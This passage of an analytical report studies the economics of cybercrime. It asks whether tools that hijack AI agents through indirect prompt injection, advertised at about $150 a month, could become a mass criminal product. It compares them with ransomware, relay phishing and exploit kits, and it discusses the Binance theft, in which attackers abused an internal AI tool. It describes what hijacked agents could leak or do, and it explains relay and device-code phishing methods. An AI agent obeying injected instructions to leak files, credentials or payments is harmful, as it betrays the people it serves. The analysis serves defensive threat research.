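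A forum heard the complaint because criminals can't sue each other. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus asks how people with such good reasons to distrust each other built an industry. He looks for the answer in reputation and in the ways criminals enforce agreements online, where they can't threaten violence. These arrangements don't always work. In September 2026 a group called ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of another group, Cl0p, and demanded money and a public apology.

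Ransomware developers are also protected because they generally hold the keys that unlock victims' files. An affiliate therefore can't easily collect a ransom and hide it from the developers.

LockBit was for years the biggest of these gangs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which found that LockBit attacks varied widely in technique because so many unconnected affiliates carried them out. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the gang's leaked management panel, found that affiliates followed much the same playbook with every victim in 51 negotiation chats. The sample is small, but it suggests that a service can work with partners who break in by very different methods, as long as they all get paid in the same way.

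However, breaking into a company takes skill, so the affiliates of ransomware-as-a-service are specialists who lack some of the tools, rather than beginners. Ransomware-as-a-service therefore fits the definition of a commodity service less well than booters do.

### How much of it there is, and what an attack earns

Ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes this count from Check Point, which found 117 active ransomware brands, up from 91 a quarter earlier. The ten most active groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Nord Security counted 2,894 attacks in the same quarter, 50% more than a year earlier.

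Leak sites are an imperfect record because the gangs write them. One group, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older cases. Victims who pay quickly may never appear.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a median payment of $400,000 and an average of $1,025,278 in the cases Coveware handled in the quarter it covers, but nearly 80% of incidents ended without payment. If one victim in five pays the average, an attack brings in an average of about $205,000 before costs, and an affiliate on an 80% share gets about $164,000. Coveware's clients can afford professional help, so the figure for all victims is probably lower. LockBit's American attacks between 2020 and 2023 earned an average of about $53,000, including the ones that earned nothing.

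At either figure, an affiliate could fail often and still profit. A buyer of hijacked agents could also tolerate a low success rate, but only if some of the agents were worth a comparable amount.

### From copied login pages to rented relays

Early phishing kits were folders of files that imitated the login page of a bank or an email provider. A criminal put the files on a hacked website, sent out links and collected the passwords that victims entered. Some developers gave their kits away but hid code in them that sent the developers a copy of every password.

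These kits became less useful as companies began to ask for a one-time code as well as a password, because a code has usually expired by the time a thief reads it. Relay phishing gets around this by putting the criminal's server between the victim and the real site during the login. The server passes the victim's password to the real site, shows the victim the site's request for a code, and passes on the code the victim enters. The site then accepts the login and issues a session cookie, which goes to the criminal. Whoever has the cookie can use the account until the session expires or somebody cancels it.

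A relay is harder to run than a copied login page because it has to keep up with every change to the real login process. This gave less skilled criminals a reason to rent one. A typical subscription includes the login pages, the relay, filters that block security scanners, a control panel that lists the captured sessions, and updates and support, often through Telegram. The customer chooses the targets and usually sends the emails.

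Tycoon 2FA appeared in 2023 and became one of the largest phishing services before its disruption. It mainly targeted Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Its pages adapted to whichever kind of second login step the victim's account used, so customers didn't need to find out beforehand. As security companies learned to recognise the pages, the developers added browser checks to block automated scanners and kept changing how they disguised the code, so subscribers could carry on sending emails much as before.

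Passkeys are a more serious obstacle. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, and the device will use it only at the real site's address, so a victim on a relay page has no usable login to give away. Criminals can still attack accounts that accept a weaker login as a backup. They can also use device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a login on their own device and persuades the victim to approve it by entering a short code on the provider's real page. The passkey works normally on that page, and the victim's approval lets the attacker in. Proofpoint has noted an increase in ready-made frameworks for device code phishing and cites them as an example of what criminals now build with help from language models.

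Phishing sellers have thus replaced their method several times without needing new customers. They still sell a session in a business email account, which buyers already know how to use. A buyer can look through the mailbox for an unpaid invoice and ask the customer to pay into a different bank account, phish the victim's colleagues from a genuine address, or sell the session to somebody planning a ransomware attack. Microsoft's login process is also standard enough that one relay works on both a dental practice and a bank. Ransomware has similarly broad reach, since almost any company will suffer if it loses its files.

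### What a hijacked agent is worth, and to whom

A popular agent could give sellers an equally standard target, but the value of a hijacked agent to a buyer depends on what the victim has connected to it, which might be a company's accounts or only a shopping list.

| What the agent can provide | Who might pay for it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Extortionists, invoice fraudsters | Limits on sending data out; victims who refuse to pay for silence |
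| Passwords and sessions | Buyers of infostealer logs, access brokers | Agents that never handle passwords; sessions tied to one device |
| Payments and purchases | Fraudsters who can receive and launder the proceeds | Confirmation requests, spending limits, reversed payments |
| Code changes | Thieves who attack companies through their software | Human review; limited permission to release code |
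| Computing power | Resellers of AI access, cryptocurrency miners | Spending caps; restrictions on keys |

The samples Proofpoint published from advertised injection tools all target business files or passwords. None targets payments, although payments look like the most direct way to profit. The sellers may have chosen what was easiest to demonstrate, but they may also know that moving money is hard. Many agents ask the user to confirm a purchase or transfer, and an account holder can cap what the agent may spend. If the payment goes through, the thief still needs an untraceable bank account or an address where someone can collect the goods, and the card company or bank may reverse the transaction. Small payments are more likely to stay under a spending limit, but then the thief needs many victims, and many small payments into one account attract attention.

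Invoice fraud could get around some of these controls. If a hijacked agent prepares a payment to a regular supplier with altered bank details, the person asked to confirm it sees a familiar name and an expected amount, and might not notice the change. A company that checks new bank details by phone would still catch the fraud, whether an agent or an employee had prepared the payment.

Stolen documents have a market too, because extortionists increasingly steal data without locking any files. Coveware describes leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, whose members have largely given up encryption and take files directly from cloud services, often after deceiving an employee. Coveware, which sells help to victims, also warns senior partners at law firms that several groups are trying to trick them personally by email and phone, and it admits that the warning is meant to frighten. With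 a hijacked assistant that can read a partner's files, these extortionists could steal the files without contacting the partner.

Fewer victims now pay for a promise to delete stolen data. They can't check whether the thieves have kept it, and the leaked chats exposed several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to simpler methods with more predictable results. An extortionist can't shut down a victim's business with an agent that can only read and send files, so the buyer would be left with the weaker threat of leaking the data.

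Data theft also makes it harder for a seller to work on commission. A ransomware developer can withhold the decryption key until paid, but someone who supplies an injection has nothing to withhold once the buyer has the documents. In Coveware's cases, criminals working alone tied with The Gentlemen for the largest share, at 6% each, which fits the idea that extortionists who only steal data need a gang less. A seller of injections would probably have to charge in advance or collect the documents and sell them separately. A buyer who pays in advance bears the whole risk that an attack fails, whereas ransomware affiliates share that risk with the developers.

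Passwords and sessions are probably the easiest things for a buyer with few skills to sell, because people who trade in infostealer logs already buy them, though they don't pay much. If the logins from one agent fetched $10, the asking price for the log from the Canadian eye clinic, a buyer would need 15 successful hijackings a month to cover a $150 subscription. Nord Security found that ransomware gangs still rely on stolen passwords, accounts without a second login step, and outdated software to get in. A hijacked agent would give them one more way in, so they'd have little reason to pay extra for it.

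Changes to code could be worth far more. A coding agent with permission to release software might let a thief add code that steals from every customer who installs the next version. Few people could do this well, and those who could are unlikely to need a beginner's service. If another programmer who knows the project has to approve each change, the thief also has to hide the code from them.

Computing power already has the most developed market of the five, but LLMjacking usually needs only an API key, so a seller gains little by taking over the whole agent.

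### The Binance theft

The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 used one of the exchange's own AI tools during the theft. The timeline suggests that the tool played a fairly small part in getting the money, so the theft is less likely to convince other criminals that hijacking agents is profitable.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) is based on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, someone posing as a project director approached another engineer through a job-hunting site. During the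 second interview, this engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer, which installed malware that Binance's security software missed.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach the internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised two more employees' computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and held a stored credential that let the attackers deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the credential to run a malicious script. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and kept moving other coins for nearly four hours.

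How the attackers abused the AI tool remains unclear. They may have given it orders from the engineer's account, or they may have exploited an ordinary weakness in its access controls, which wouldn't have required a model to follow their instructions. Either way, they had broken into Binance before they reached the tool. The tool helped them move from one computer to others, but the money came from the deployment token and the wallets.

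This timeline fits Ori Segal's argument that only the AI tool was new. Segal also told The Jerusalem Post that this was the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so it benefits from publicity about a theft that began with fake interviews. Segal's main recommendation, which has nothing to do with AI, is that programmers run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards) and never on a work computer.

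The attackers don't resemble the customers of a criminal service either. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service hold a North Korean hacking group responsible, an accusation that North Korea rejects. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. A government-backed group can keep going after that many failures and spend nearly five months on one target, but somebody paying a monthly subscription can't. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that the attackers rented a hijacking tool.

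They also had to launder the money, using thousands of apparently automated transactions that mostly converted it into the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, and a court has allowed American authorities to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). An unskilled buyer who had somehow gained access to the wallets would have faced the same freezes without the same launderers to help move the money.

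Such a buyer would have done better to sell the access much earlier. By September, the malware on the second engineer's computer gave its operators a way into Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. An access broker could have sold that access even if Binance had never installed an AI tool.

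## Would sellers rather sell than use? The evidence from underground prices

An attacker who can reliably take over other people's agents could search those people's inboxes and sell what turns up. The attacker could also rent the method to strangers for about $150 a month, the price Proofpoint saw in advertisements. If using the method earns far more than that, it's odd that anyone would rent it out at that price.

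In 2009, Herley and Florêncio raised the same puzzle about stolen credit cards in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. Sellers on criminal chat channels asked between 50 cents and $12 for a card number, even when the card had several thousand dollars of credit left. One offer was for 40,000 financial accounts, with a face value of $10 million, at less than $500. Sellers who couldn't turn the cards into cash could surely have found a partner willing to do it for less than 99% of the proceeds.

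### A market full of cheats

Herley and Florêncio argue that prices were low because buyers expected sellers to cheat them. The channels were full of "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed an arithmetic check that every real number passes. Even a seller with a real card could sell it to ten people, who would then race to empty it.

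Economists call this a market for lemons, after a paper by George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose the quality of a product, q, varies evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every item could be sold at a price that suited both sides. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price p, only sellers with goods worth less than p come forward, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than the asking price, whatever that price is, so nothing sells.

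In practice some trade survives, and sellers who cheat, known as rippers, act as a tax on it. Herley and Florêncio start with an average fraud loss of $350 per stolen card and suppose that banks block 90% of the fraud, which leaves $35. A buyer who pays $3.50 per card and wants to double the money can do so even if 80% of sellers are rippers, because 20% of $35 is $7. Over 1,000 sales the honest sellers earn $700 and the rippers $2,800. The 80% follows from the chosen figures and isn't a measurement. None of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had documented a confirmed sale.

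Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who have proved reliable. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers. Organised gangs would keep the most profitable goods to themselves, and the open channels would contain newcomers, rippers, and goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money.

A tool for hijacking agents would be an especially good product for a ripper, a seller who cheats buyers, because it is hard to tell why an attack failed. If a buyer sends out 10,000 injections and gets nothing back, the injection may be worthless, but the seller can blame a spam filter, recipients who don't use agents, or a recent update to the model.

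### Reasons to sell something that works

Still, someone with a good product may have good reason to sell it rather than use it. A person who is skilled at misleading language models may not know how to launder a payment or negotiate with a law firm whose files they have stolen. Selling to someone who does makes sense, even at a steep discount.

Gangs also have limited time. Somebody has to search each inbox, and a thief with 5,000 hijacked agents couldn't get through them all before the owners noticed, so the ones left over are worth more to a stranger. The seller of an injection, by contrast, can rent it out and keep using it. But each extra customer sends more messages containing the text, and every message gives developers another chance to see it and block it. An attacker with a few rich targets in mind would therefore keep a good injection private, while one who expects developers to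 block it within weeks might as well rent it to everybody.

Renting also gives sellers a regular income instead of an uncertain one, because customers owe the fee even if every attack fails. The customers send the messages and handle the stolen goods themselves. The Lurk gang made a similar choice when it opened its Angler exploit kit to paying customers as its income from bank theft fell.

Criminals have also found ways to control cheating. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian forum, given the pseudonym RuMarket. Getting in took about six months, because administrators wanted evidence that an applicant had been active on related forums. They systematically punished rippers, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Only 18% of sellers offered their first package on the day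 they joined, and 32% had been members for at least a year. Such delays limit how much a ripper can earn from repeated fraud.

Most of the exploits on sale at RuMarket also came with a CVE number, which identifies a software flaw in a public catalogue, so buyers could check what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In a sample of 19 advertisements, five of the nine that gave CVE numbers showed signs of trade, compared with one of the five that gave no description.

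Injections have no equivalent catalogue. A buyer who sees the text before paying can simply copy it, but one who doesn't must trust the seller that it works. Escrow doesn't solve this, because a third party can confirm that a file arrived but can't easily check the seller's claim that most agents will obey it.

### What sold on anonymous markets

The most detailed evidence on what becomes a commodity comes from eight online anonymous markets, which worked like eBay, with escrow and customer reviews. *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (Van Wegberg, 2020) covers them from 2011 to 2017, beginning with Silk Road and ending with AlphaBay. The data include about 44,000 listings, excluding most drug listings, and more than 564,000 transactions. Software sorted the listings into ten components that a criminal business might buy, plus goods for ordinary consumers, such as stolen Netflix accounts. The study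 counted each review as a sale, which gives a minimum because many customers don't leave reviews.

| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 | Median asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (mainly stolen card details and other ways to get money) | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Botnets (networks of infected computers) | 125 | $46,904 | $14.73 |
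| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,070 | $5.41 |

Cash-out goods brought in about 93% of the revenue from all ten components. The exploits earned roughly as much in six years as Blackhole's author made in 11 days. The random sample that van Wegberg and colleagues labelled by hand contained no customer support for scams and no web injects (code that alters a bank's page in the victim's browser).

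Van Wegberg explains this with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something rather than make it themselves. Strangers can trade anonymously when one unit of a product is as good as another. If the product has to fit a particular customer or target, buyer and seller need to talk and trust each other, so the trade moves to private deals or stays inside the gang. Anonymous sale therefore suits a password that an agent has leaked, but not an injection that somebody has to adapt to one company's finance assistant.

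The low figures for attack tools are partly due to where the researchers looked. These markets suited single purchases better than subscriptions, so the researchers would have missed most rented exploit kits, and a similar study today would miss injection generators. The software also misclassified about a quarter of the listings in tests, but the gap between $7.9 million and $17,603 is much too large for such errors to explain. Specialised shops have since sold stolen data in large quantities. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) cites one marketplace that sold 4,368,909 units of victims' data between January 2021 and March 2022, or nearly 300,000 a month.

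### What exploits cost, and whether buyers used them

On RuMarket, where sellers did rent out attack tools, prices were higher. Allodi read 194 discussion threads from July 2010 to April 2017 and found 89 exploits for sale in 38 packages. The 26 packages sold as standalone exploits had a median price of $3,000 and usually contained one exploit. Six exploit kits rented for a median of $400 for periods of a week to a month, and typically contained seven exploits. A kit's developer could charge less because many customers shared the cost.

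Kit rents fell over the seven years, while prices for malware with built-in exploits rose. Each trend is based on only six packages, so neither is very reliable, but they fit the idea that competition makes a standard service cheaper while specialised tools stay expensive.

Sellers could also have reported flaws lawfully for a reward. The median exploit on RuMarket cost about $2,000, while Google paid $1,000 or less for most of the flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser. Lawful rewards for injections may be even less tempting, since the injection contest paid under $5 per successful attack.

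Allodi then checked whether criminals used the exploits they could buy, by comparing 78 of them with records of large-scale attacks from the security company Symantec. Sixty-six appeared in the records. With other factors held constant, doubling a package's price roughly halved the odds that its exploits would appear, and doubling the replies to its advertisement roughly doubled those odds. Symantec's records cover mass attacks on consumers' computers, so an expensive exploit used only against three chosen companies would count as unused. The finding therefore applies to mass crime, where high prices seem to discourage use. At $150 a month, the injection generators cost no more than the cheapest kit on RuMarket, so their price is unlikely to deter buyers.

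### Asking prices in 2025 and 2026

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes two criminal AI products with posted prices, neither of which attacks other people's agents. MessiahGPT is a chatbot for writing malware, phishing pages and fraud scripts. Its operator claims to have trained it from scratch with no safety rules, but Trellix couldn't verify this. APEX AI takes a company's web address and plans attacks on the company. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) dates one advertisement for APEX AI to 12 April 2026. The seller calls it "a tool, not a wizard" and tells people who expect a finished virus from one prompt to go elsewhere.

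The prices for access to company networks come from two surveys of criminal forums by the security company Rapid7. The later one is *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026).

| On sale | Asking price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Infostealer log from a Canadian eye clinic | $10 | The AI-sorted marketplace that Hudson Rock found in November 2026 |
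| Network access, three forums | Average just over $2,700; nearly 40% at $500–$1,000 | Rapid7, second half of 2024 |
| Network access, five forums | Average $113,275 | Rapid7, second half of 2025 |
| Network access, RAMP forum only | Average about $6,400 | Rapid7, second half of 2025 |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month, after 50 free queries | Trellix, 2026 |
| APEX AI | $100 a month, as an introductory offer | Trellix, 2026 |
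| Injection generators | From about $150 a month | Proofpoint, July 2026 |

These are asking prices, which can be far from what buyers pay. Some sellers on the anonymous markets raised a price to an absurd level when they ran out of stock, to keep the listing and its reviews. Van Wegberg describes one such listing whose true price was known only because a customer had written "good product for $10".

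Average prices can also mislead because they depend on which forums are surveyed. Network access appears to have become about 40 times more expensive in a year, and Rapid7 concludes that brokers have become greedier and moved on to larger victims. But Rapid7 also added two forums to its survey, including DarkForums, which had by far the highest prices. On the forums covered in both years, the changes were much smaller and mixed, with the average rising sixfold on Exploit and halving on BreachForums. A few sellers can also dominate a forum, as on RAMP, where two accounts posted nearly 79% of the threads.

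An offer to buy is better evidence because it shows what somebody is prepared to pay. Trellix found an automated buyer of stolen Claude sessions that paid between 50 cents and $35 each, depending on the subscription type and remaining usage allowance.

### What a $150 subscription has to earn

A buyer's monthly profit from an injection tool is the number of messages sent, times the share that reach an agent with useful access, times the success rate, times the value of each success, minus costs.

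Suppose the buyer sends 100,000 emails a month. At $80 per million, an old quoted price that Herley and Florêncio mention, sending them would add $8 to the subscription and bring costs to $158. The success rate might be 1%, which is within the range for all attempts in the injection contest, or 44%, the lowest rate at which attacks that had beaten the best-defended model also worked on other models. A success might yield a login worth $10, like the eye clinic's log, or access to a company network worth $750, the middle of Rapid7's most common price band.

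The number of emails and the share that reach a useful agent are both assumptions. The share has to allow for spam filters, recipients without an agent, and agents that can't do anything profitable. The table uses three values for this share.

| Share reaching a useful agent (assumed) | 1% success, $10 each | 44% success, $10 each | 1% success, $750 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −$157 | −$114 | −$83 |
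| 1 in 1,000 | −$148 | +$282 | +$592 |
| 1 in 100 | −$58 | +$4,242 | +$7,342 |

With a weak attack and cheap logins, the buyer loses money in every row. With the better attack alone, the buyer breaks even when about one message in 2,800 reaches a useful agent. With the more valuable victims alone, the buyer breaks even at about one in 4,700. At one in 10,000, neither improvement is enough by itself to avoid a loss. Over much of the plausible range, then, whether the buyer makes money depends on the share of messages that reach a useful agent, which nobody has measured. That share should rise as more people connect agents to their email, unless developers restrict what those agents can do.

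Sending more messages adds little profit when the attack is weak. In the middle row, with $10 logins, each message earns a hundredth of a cent on average and costs nearly as much to send. The buyer would need to send about 7.5 million a month to break even, which would give filters and developers many chances to notice the attack. One real spam campaign sent 350 million emails and made 28 sales, bringing in $2,731.88, according to research that Herley and Florêncio cite. Sending those emails at the quoted price would have cost $28,000.

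The profits in the table also leave out the value of the buyer's time. For someone who values it at $10 an hour, 28 hours of preparing lists and sorting stolen files would wipe out the $282 profit. The $592 is based on an average of one success a month, and a buyer with that average would have no success in more than a third of months. Many would probably conclude that the tool was a fraud and cancel.

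Suppose the same person instead rents a phishing service, also for $150, and sends the same number of emails to steal the same $10 logins. The service pays for itself if about one recipient in 6,300 gives up a working session. An injection tool needs the same number of successes but can get them only from inboxes with a useful agent, while almost every inbox has a person who might click. If the logins are equally valuable, injection is the better purchase when the share of messages that reach a useful agent, multiplied by the injection success rate, exceeds the share of recipients who fall for phishing. If one message in a thousand reached such an agent and 44% of those injections succeeded, phishing would still be the better purchase if more than one recipient in about 2,300 fell for it.

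With the 44% attack and $10 logins in the middle row, a seller who used the tool would clear $432 a month. Renting it to three subscribers at $150 each would bring in $450 without the seller sending any emails. In the most profitable case, using the tool would earn about as much as renting it to 50 subscribers. The $150 price therefore makes most sense if the attack earns modest sums or the seller can't exploit it alone. But competition can also push down the rent of an attack that works very well, so a low price doesn't prove that the attack is poor.

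### What a change in price would mean

A falling price is hard to interpret without knowing the number of customers. If renewals rise as the price drops, sellers are probably competing for a growing market, but if customers leave, the product is probably failing. SOCRadar reports that the original WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, cost about €60 to €100 a month in 2023, and that a similar product, MessiahGPT, now starts at $8. The lower price may reflect competition, cheaper models or a lack of people willing to pay more.

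Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon sees free versions and tiered prices as signs of a sophisticated market. Free versions help with the lemons problem, because a buyer can test a chatbot before paying. But both practices are easy to copy. Rapid7 also calls the prices of criminal AI services "indicative, not definitive".

In a mature trade in hijacked agents, prices would vary with what the buyer gets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* notes that brokers of network access already cite the victim's revenue to justify their prices. Sellers of hijacked agents would similarly charge more for an assistant that can approve invoices than for one that can only read a calendar. Rival sellers' prices for the same product would also converge. A sharp price rise after a competitor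 disappeared would suggest real demand, as when the rent for the Neutrino exploit kit doubled after its rival Angler vanished.

Fraud is more likely when a new seller offers a lot for a low price, wants a large payment in advance and refuses escrow. Allodi found four standalone exploit packages with no sign of trade, all priced between $100 and $300, far below the average. A fraudulent seller may also keep the price the same and rename the product whenever complaints build up.

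If a product were failing, sellers would discount it after developers' updates. Java exploits on RuMarket lost value quickly as they aged, while those for Adobe and Microsoft software held their price much better, although Allodi had data on only five standalone Java exploits. If sellers of injections began to cut prices, extend subscriptions for free or switch from monthly to daily rental each time a large AI company released a new model, their attacks would probably be losing effectiveness faster than they could replace them.

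If sellers switched from monthly fees to charging for each hijacked agent, as in the pay-per-install trade, that would be better evidence that their service works than any discount, because a scammer with nothing to deliver wouldn't get paid.

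## How long earlier techniques took to become products, and which agent products would come first

Sellers had advertised injection generators for only about five months by December 2026, so it is too early to tell from prices whether the business will last. Earlier techniques give a rough idea of how long success can take. The useful dates for each are the first public demonstration, the first use by criminals, the first product for sale, and the start of mass use (thousands of attacks or victims), though these steps don't always come in that order.

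### Ransomware needed a way to collect the money

In 1989 somebody distributed floppy disks with a program that offered to assess the user's risk of catching AIDS. It later scrambled the victim's files and demanded a fee of $189, payable by cheque to Panama, according to Hampton and Baig's *Ransomware* (2015). The program's code contained the key for unscrambling the files, so anyone who examined the code could restore them.

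Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an attacker could avoid this mistake. The attacker makes a pair of keys, one that locks and one that unlocks, and puts only the locking key in the program. On each computer, the program locks the files with a new random key, locks that key with the attacker's locking key, and erases the unlocked copy of the random key. Victims then need the attacker's help to recover their files, and a key that one victim buys won't unlock another's. Young and Yung tested a working version on a Macintosh, with precautions to stop it spreading.

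Criminals took years to develop effective ransomware. The first serious attempt, GPCode, appeared in December 2004. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) describes a criminal who made many mistakes before getting it right. Hampton and Baig compared 29 strains and rated the encryption in a November 2010 version of GPCode as sound, but its system for confirming payments as incomplete. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, had sound encryption and accepted bitcoin. When police and security companies shut down the network that spread it, they found a database of about 500,000 victims.

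Encrypting ransomware went on sale after that. CTB-Locker's seller began advertising it in June 2014 for $3,000 a month, including support, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A researcher quoted in the article said customers could keep using the system after their support ended, so the $3,000 may have been a single payment. *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023) dates the first ransomware-as-a-service to 2012, but that service, Reveton, locked the computer without encrypting its files.

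Hernandez-Castro and colleagues say bitcoin played a "fundamental role" in CryptoLocker's success. But bitcoin had existed since 2009, so it can't have been enough by itself. Criminals needed a currency that was hard to trace and that ordinary people could buy. Even in 2017, some victims willing to pay probably couldn't get bitcoin in time.

### Relay phishing went on sale too early

The obvious starting date for relay phishing is 2017, when the programmer Kuba Gretzky released Evilginx, a tool for testing companies' defences. Hackers soon used it to steal passwords and sell access, according to The Record's *Evilginx's creator reckons with the dark side of red-team tools*. Microsoft describes a relay campaign that tried to target more than 10,000 organisations from September 2021. Measured from Evilginx's release to that campaign, the technique took about four years to reach mass use.

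But Gretzky acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Evilginx* that the idea wasn't new. In July 2006 criminals set up a fake site for Citibank's business customers that checked each login with the real bank and so rejected false passwords. F-Secure called this the first such attack on an online bank. Schneier writes in *Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (2006) that he had predicted it a year earlier.

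A kit was on sale within about six months. Keizer (2007) reports that the security company RSA found one for about $1,000 that worked against many banks and required no technical expertise. Other kits cost up to $200 and each imitated only one bank. RSA had seen only about a dozen attacks with the new kit, but Marc Gaffan, an RSA executive, thought it was underpriced and said, "There's a good chance that this will take off." He expected a rapid rise, but the campaign that Microsoft describes began 14 years and eight months later. There may have been other large campaigns before it.

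Most criminals in 2007 probably had no use for a relay. If a password is enough to get into an account, a copied login page is cheaper and easier to run. Microsoft says criminals developed the relay method to get past logins that require a second step, and demand grew as more organisations adopted those logins. One seller, which Microsoft calls DEV-1101, began advertising a relay kit around May 2022 and charged $100 a month from June. By early 2023 the price was $300, or $1,000 for a "VIP" licence, and customers were sending millions of phishing emails a day.

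### Three quicker markets

Denial of service for hire became a product sooner. *FBI busts alleged DDoS Mafia* (Poulsen, 2004) reports what American officials called the first criminal case over such a scheme. Prosecutors accused Jay Echouafni, who ran an online satellite television business, of paying for attacks on three competitors. Booters existed by 2005. By 2013, researchers had analysed one booter's leaked records, which listed 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in 52 days. Another booter, Quantum Stresser, took more than 80,000 subscriptions between its launch in 2012 and November 2018, according to the American Department of Justice.

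Echouafni bought an attack to knock three competitors offline, which few people need to do. But online gamers may want to disconnect an opponent every evening, so they probably gave booters the large, regular demand that the early trade lacked.

Browser exploit kits were on sale by 2006 but became much easier to use after Blackhole introduced rental in 2010. LLMjacking needed no new discovery. Sysdig reported it in May 2024, and criminals were reselling access by September, because cloud logins were already easy to steal and many people wanted to use expensive models.

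| Technique | Public demonstration | Criminal use | Product for sale | Mass use | From sale to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting ransomware | 1996 | December 2004 | June 2014 | 2013 | Mass use came about a year earlier |
| Relay phishing | 2017 (first public tool) | July 2006 | January 2007 | September 2021 | 14 years 8 months |
| Denial of service for hire | No clear date | By August 2004 | By 2005 | By 2013 | About 8 years |
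| Browser exploits | No clear date | By 2006 | 2006 | By 2012 | About 6 years |
| LLMjacking | None needed | By May 2024 | By September 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | December 2025 | July 2026 (advertisements) | Not yet | – |

Several of these dates are only the latest possible ones, and the 2026 date for mass LLMjacking is a judgement based on victims' bills and the number of resellers.

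Brodt and colleagues date prompt injection to September 2022 and its indirect form to 2023. A criminal tried the indirect form on an advertising checker less than three years later. Ransomware, by comparison, took more than eight years to get from Young and Yung's demonstration to GPCode. Indirect prompt injection has therefore reached the third step, if an advertisement without a confirmed sale counts.

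If injection now took as long as LLMjacking to go from sale to mass use, it would get there in 2028, or in March 2041 if it took as long as relay phishing. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, so it is more useful to look at what made the earlier techniques spread. Relay phishing became popular when a change in ordinary logins made the older method less effective. Injection would probably become popular if many people let agents handle email and money without approving each action, especially if stealing passwords also became harder.

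### Techniques that never became products

All five earlier techniques in the table reached a mass market because the table includes only successes. It shows how long success can take, but not how likely it is. If researchers had demonstrated 50 attacks and five had become products, a table of those five would make success look far too likely, because it would leave out the other 45.

Rowhammer, the memory attack that Collier and Clayton use as an example, is one of the missing cases. It works in laboratories, but criminals never used it widely, presumably because they have easier ways to break into a computer.

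The 1996 ransomware paper contains others. Young and Yung wanted to create a virus that victims could not remove without losing their data, but they couldn't show that one was possible. They also described a virus that would manage its keys across several infected machines. Criminals adopted the simpler extortion scheme. In a later essay, also called *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung argue that most attacks of this family are designed to steal information unnoticed and that security companies still overlook them. (Somebody could be using such an attack without anyone knowing, so these are less certain failures than Rowhammer.)

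An attack can also reach the market and then fail. TorLocker, a 2014 ransomware program, used strong encryption, but its developers made so many mistakes that victims could recover their files without paying in more than 70% of cases. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues name 12 other programs with serious flaws and say there were dozens more.

A new attack also has to be better than what criminals already use. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026), a study of 1,300 phishing kits, found that most of the kits it could identify used simple, well-known techniques to build their pages, so the people who buy these kits evidently don't need the latest research.

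The waits in the table are probably too short as well, because techniques that haven't yet become products have no end date and can't be counted. In 2010, relay phishing would have looked like a failed product. Some techniques that look like failures today may also become products if conditions change.

Criminals have already tried indirect prompt injection and offered tools for it, so it has got further than many laboratory attacks. It would be fairer to compare it with other attacks that sellers have advertised. Researchers with access to old forum archives could list the first advertisements for, say, 100 new attack tools and count how many still had paying customers three years later. That would give a much better estimate of the odds that an attack tool keeps its customers than a table of famous successes would.

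### Five products a seller could offer

Most of the techniques in the table supported more than one kind of business. Agent hijacking could support at least five.

| Product | Closest precedent | Likely buyer | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
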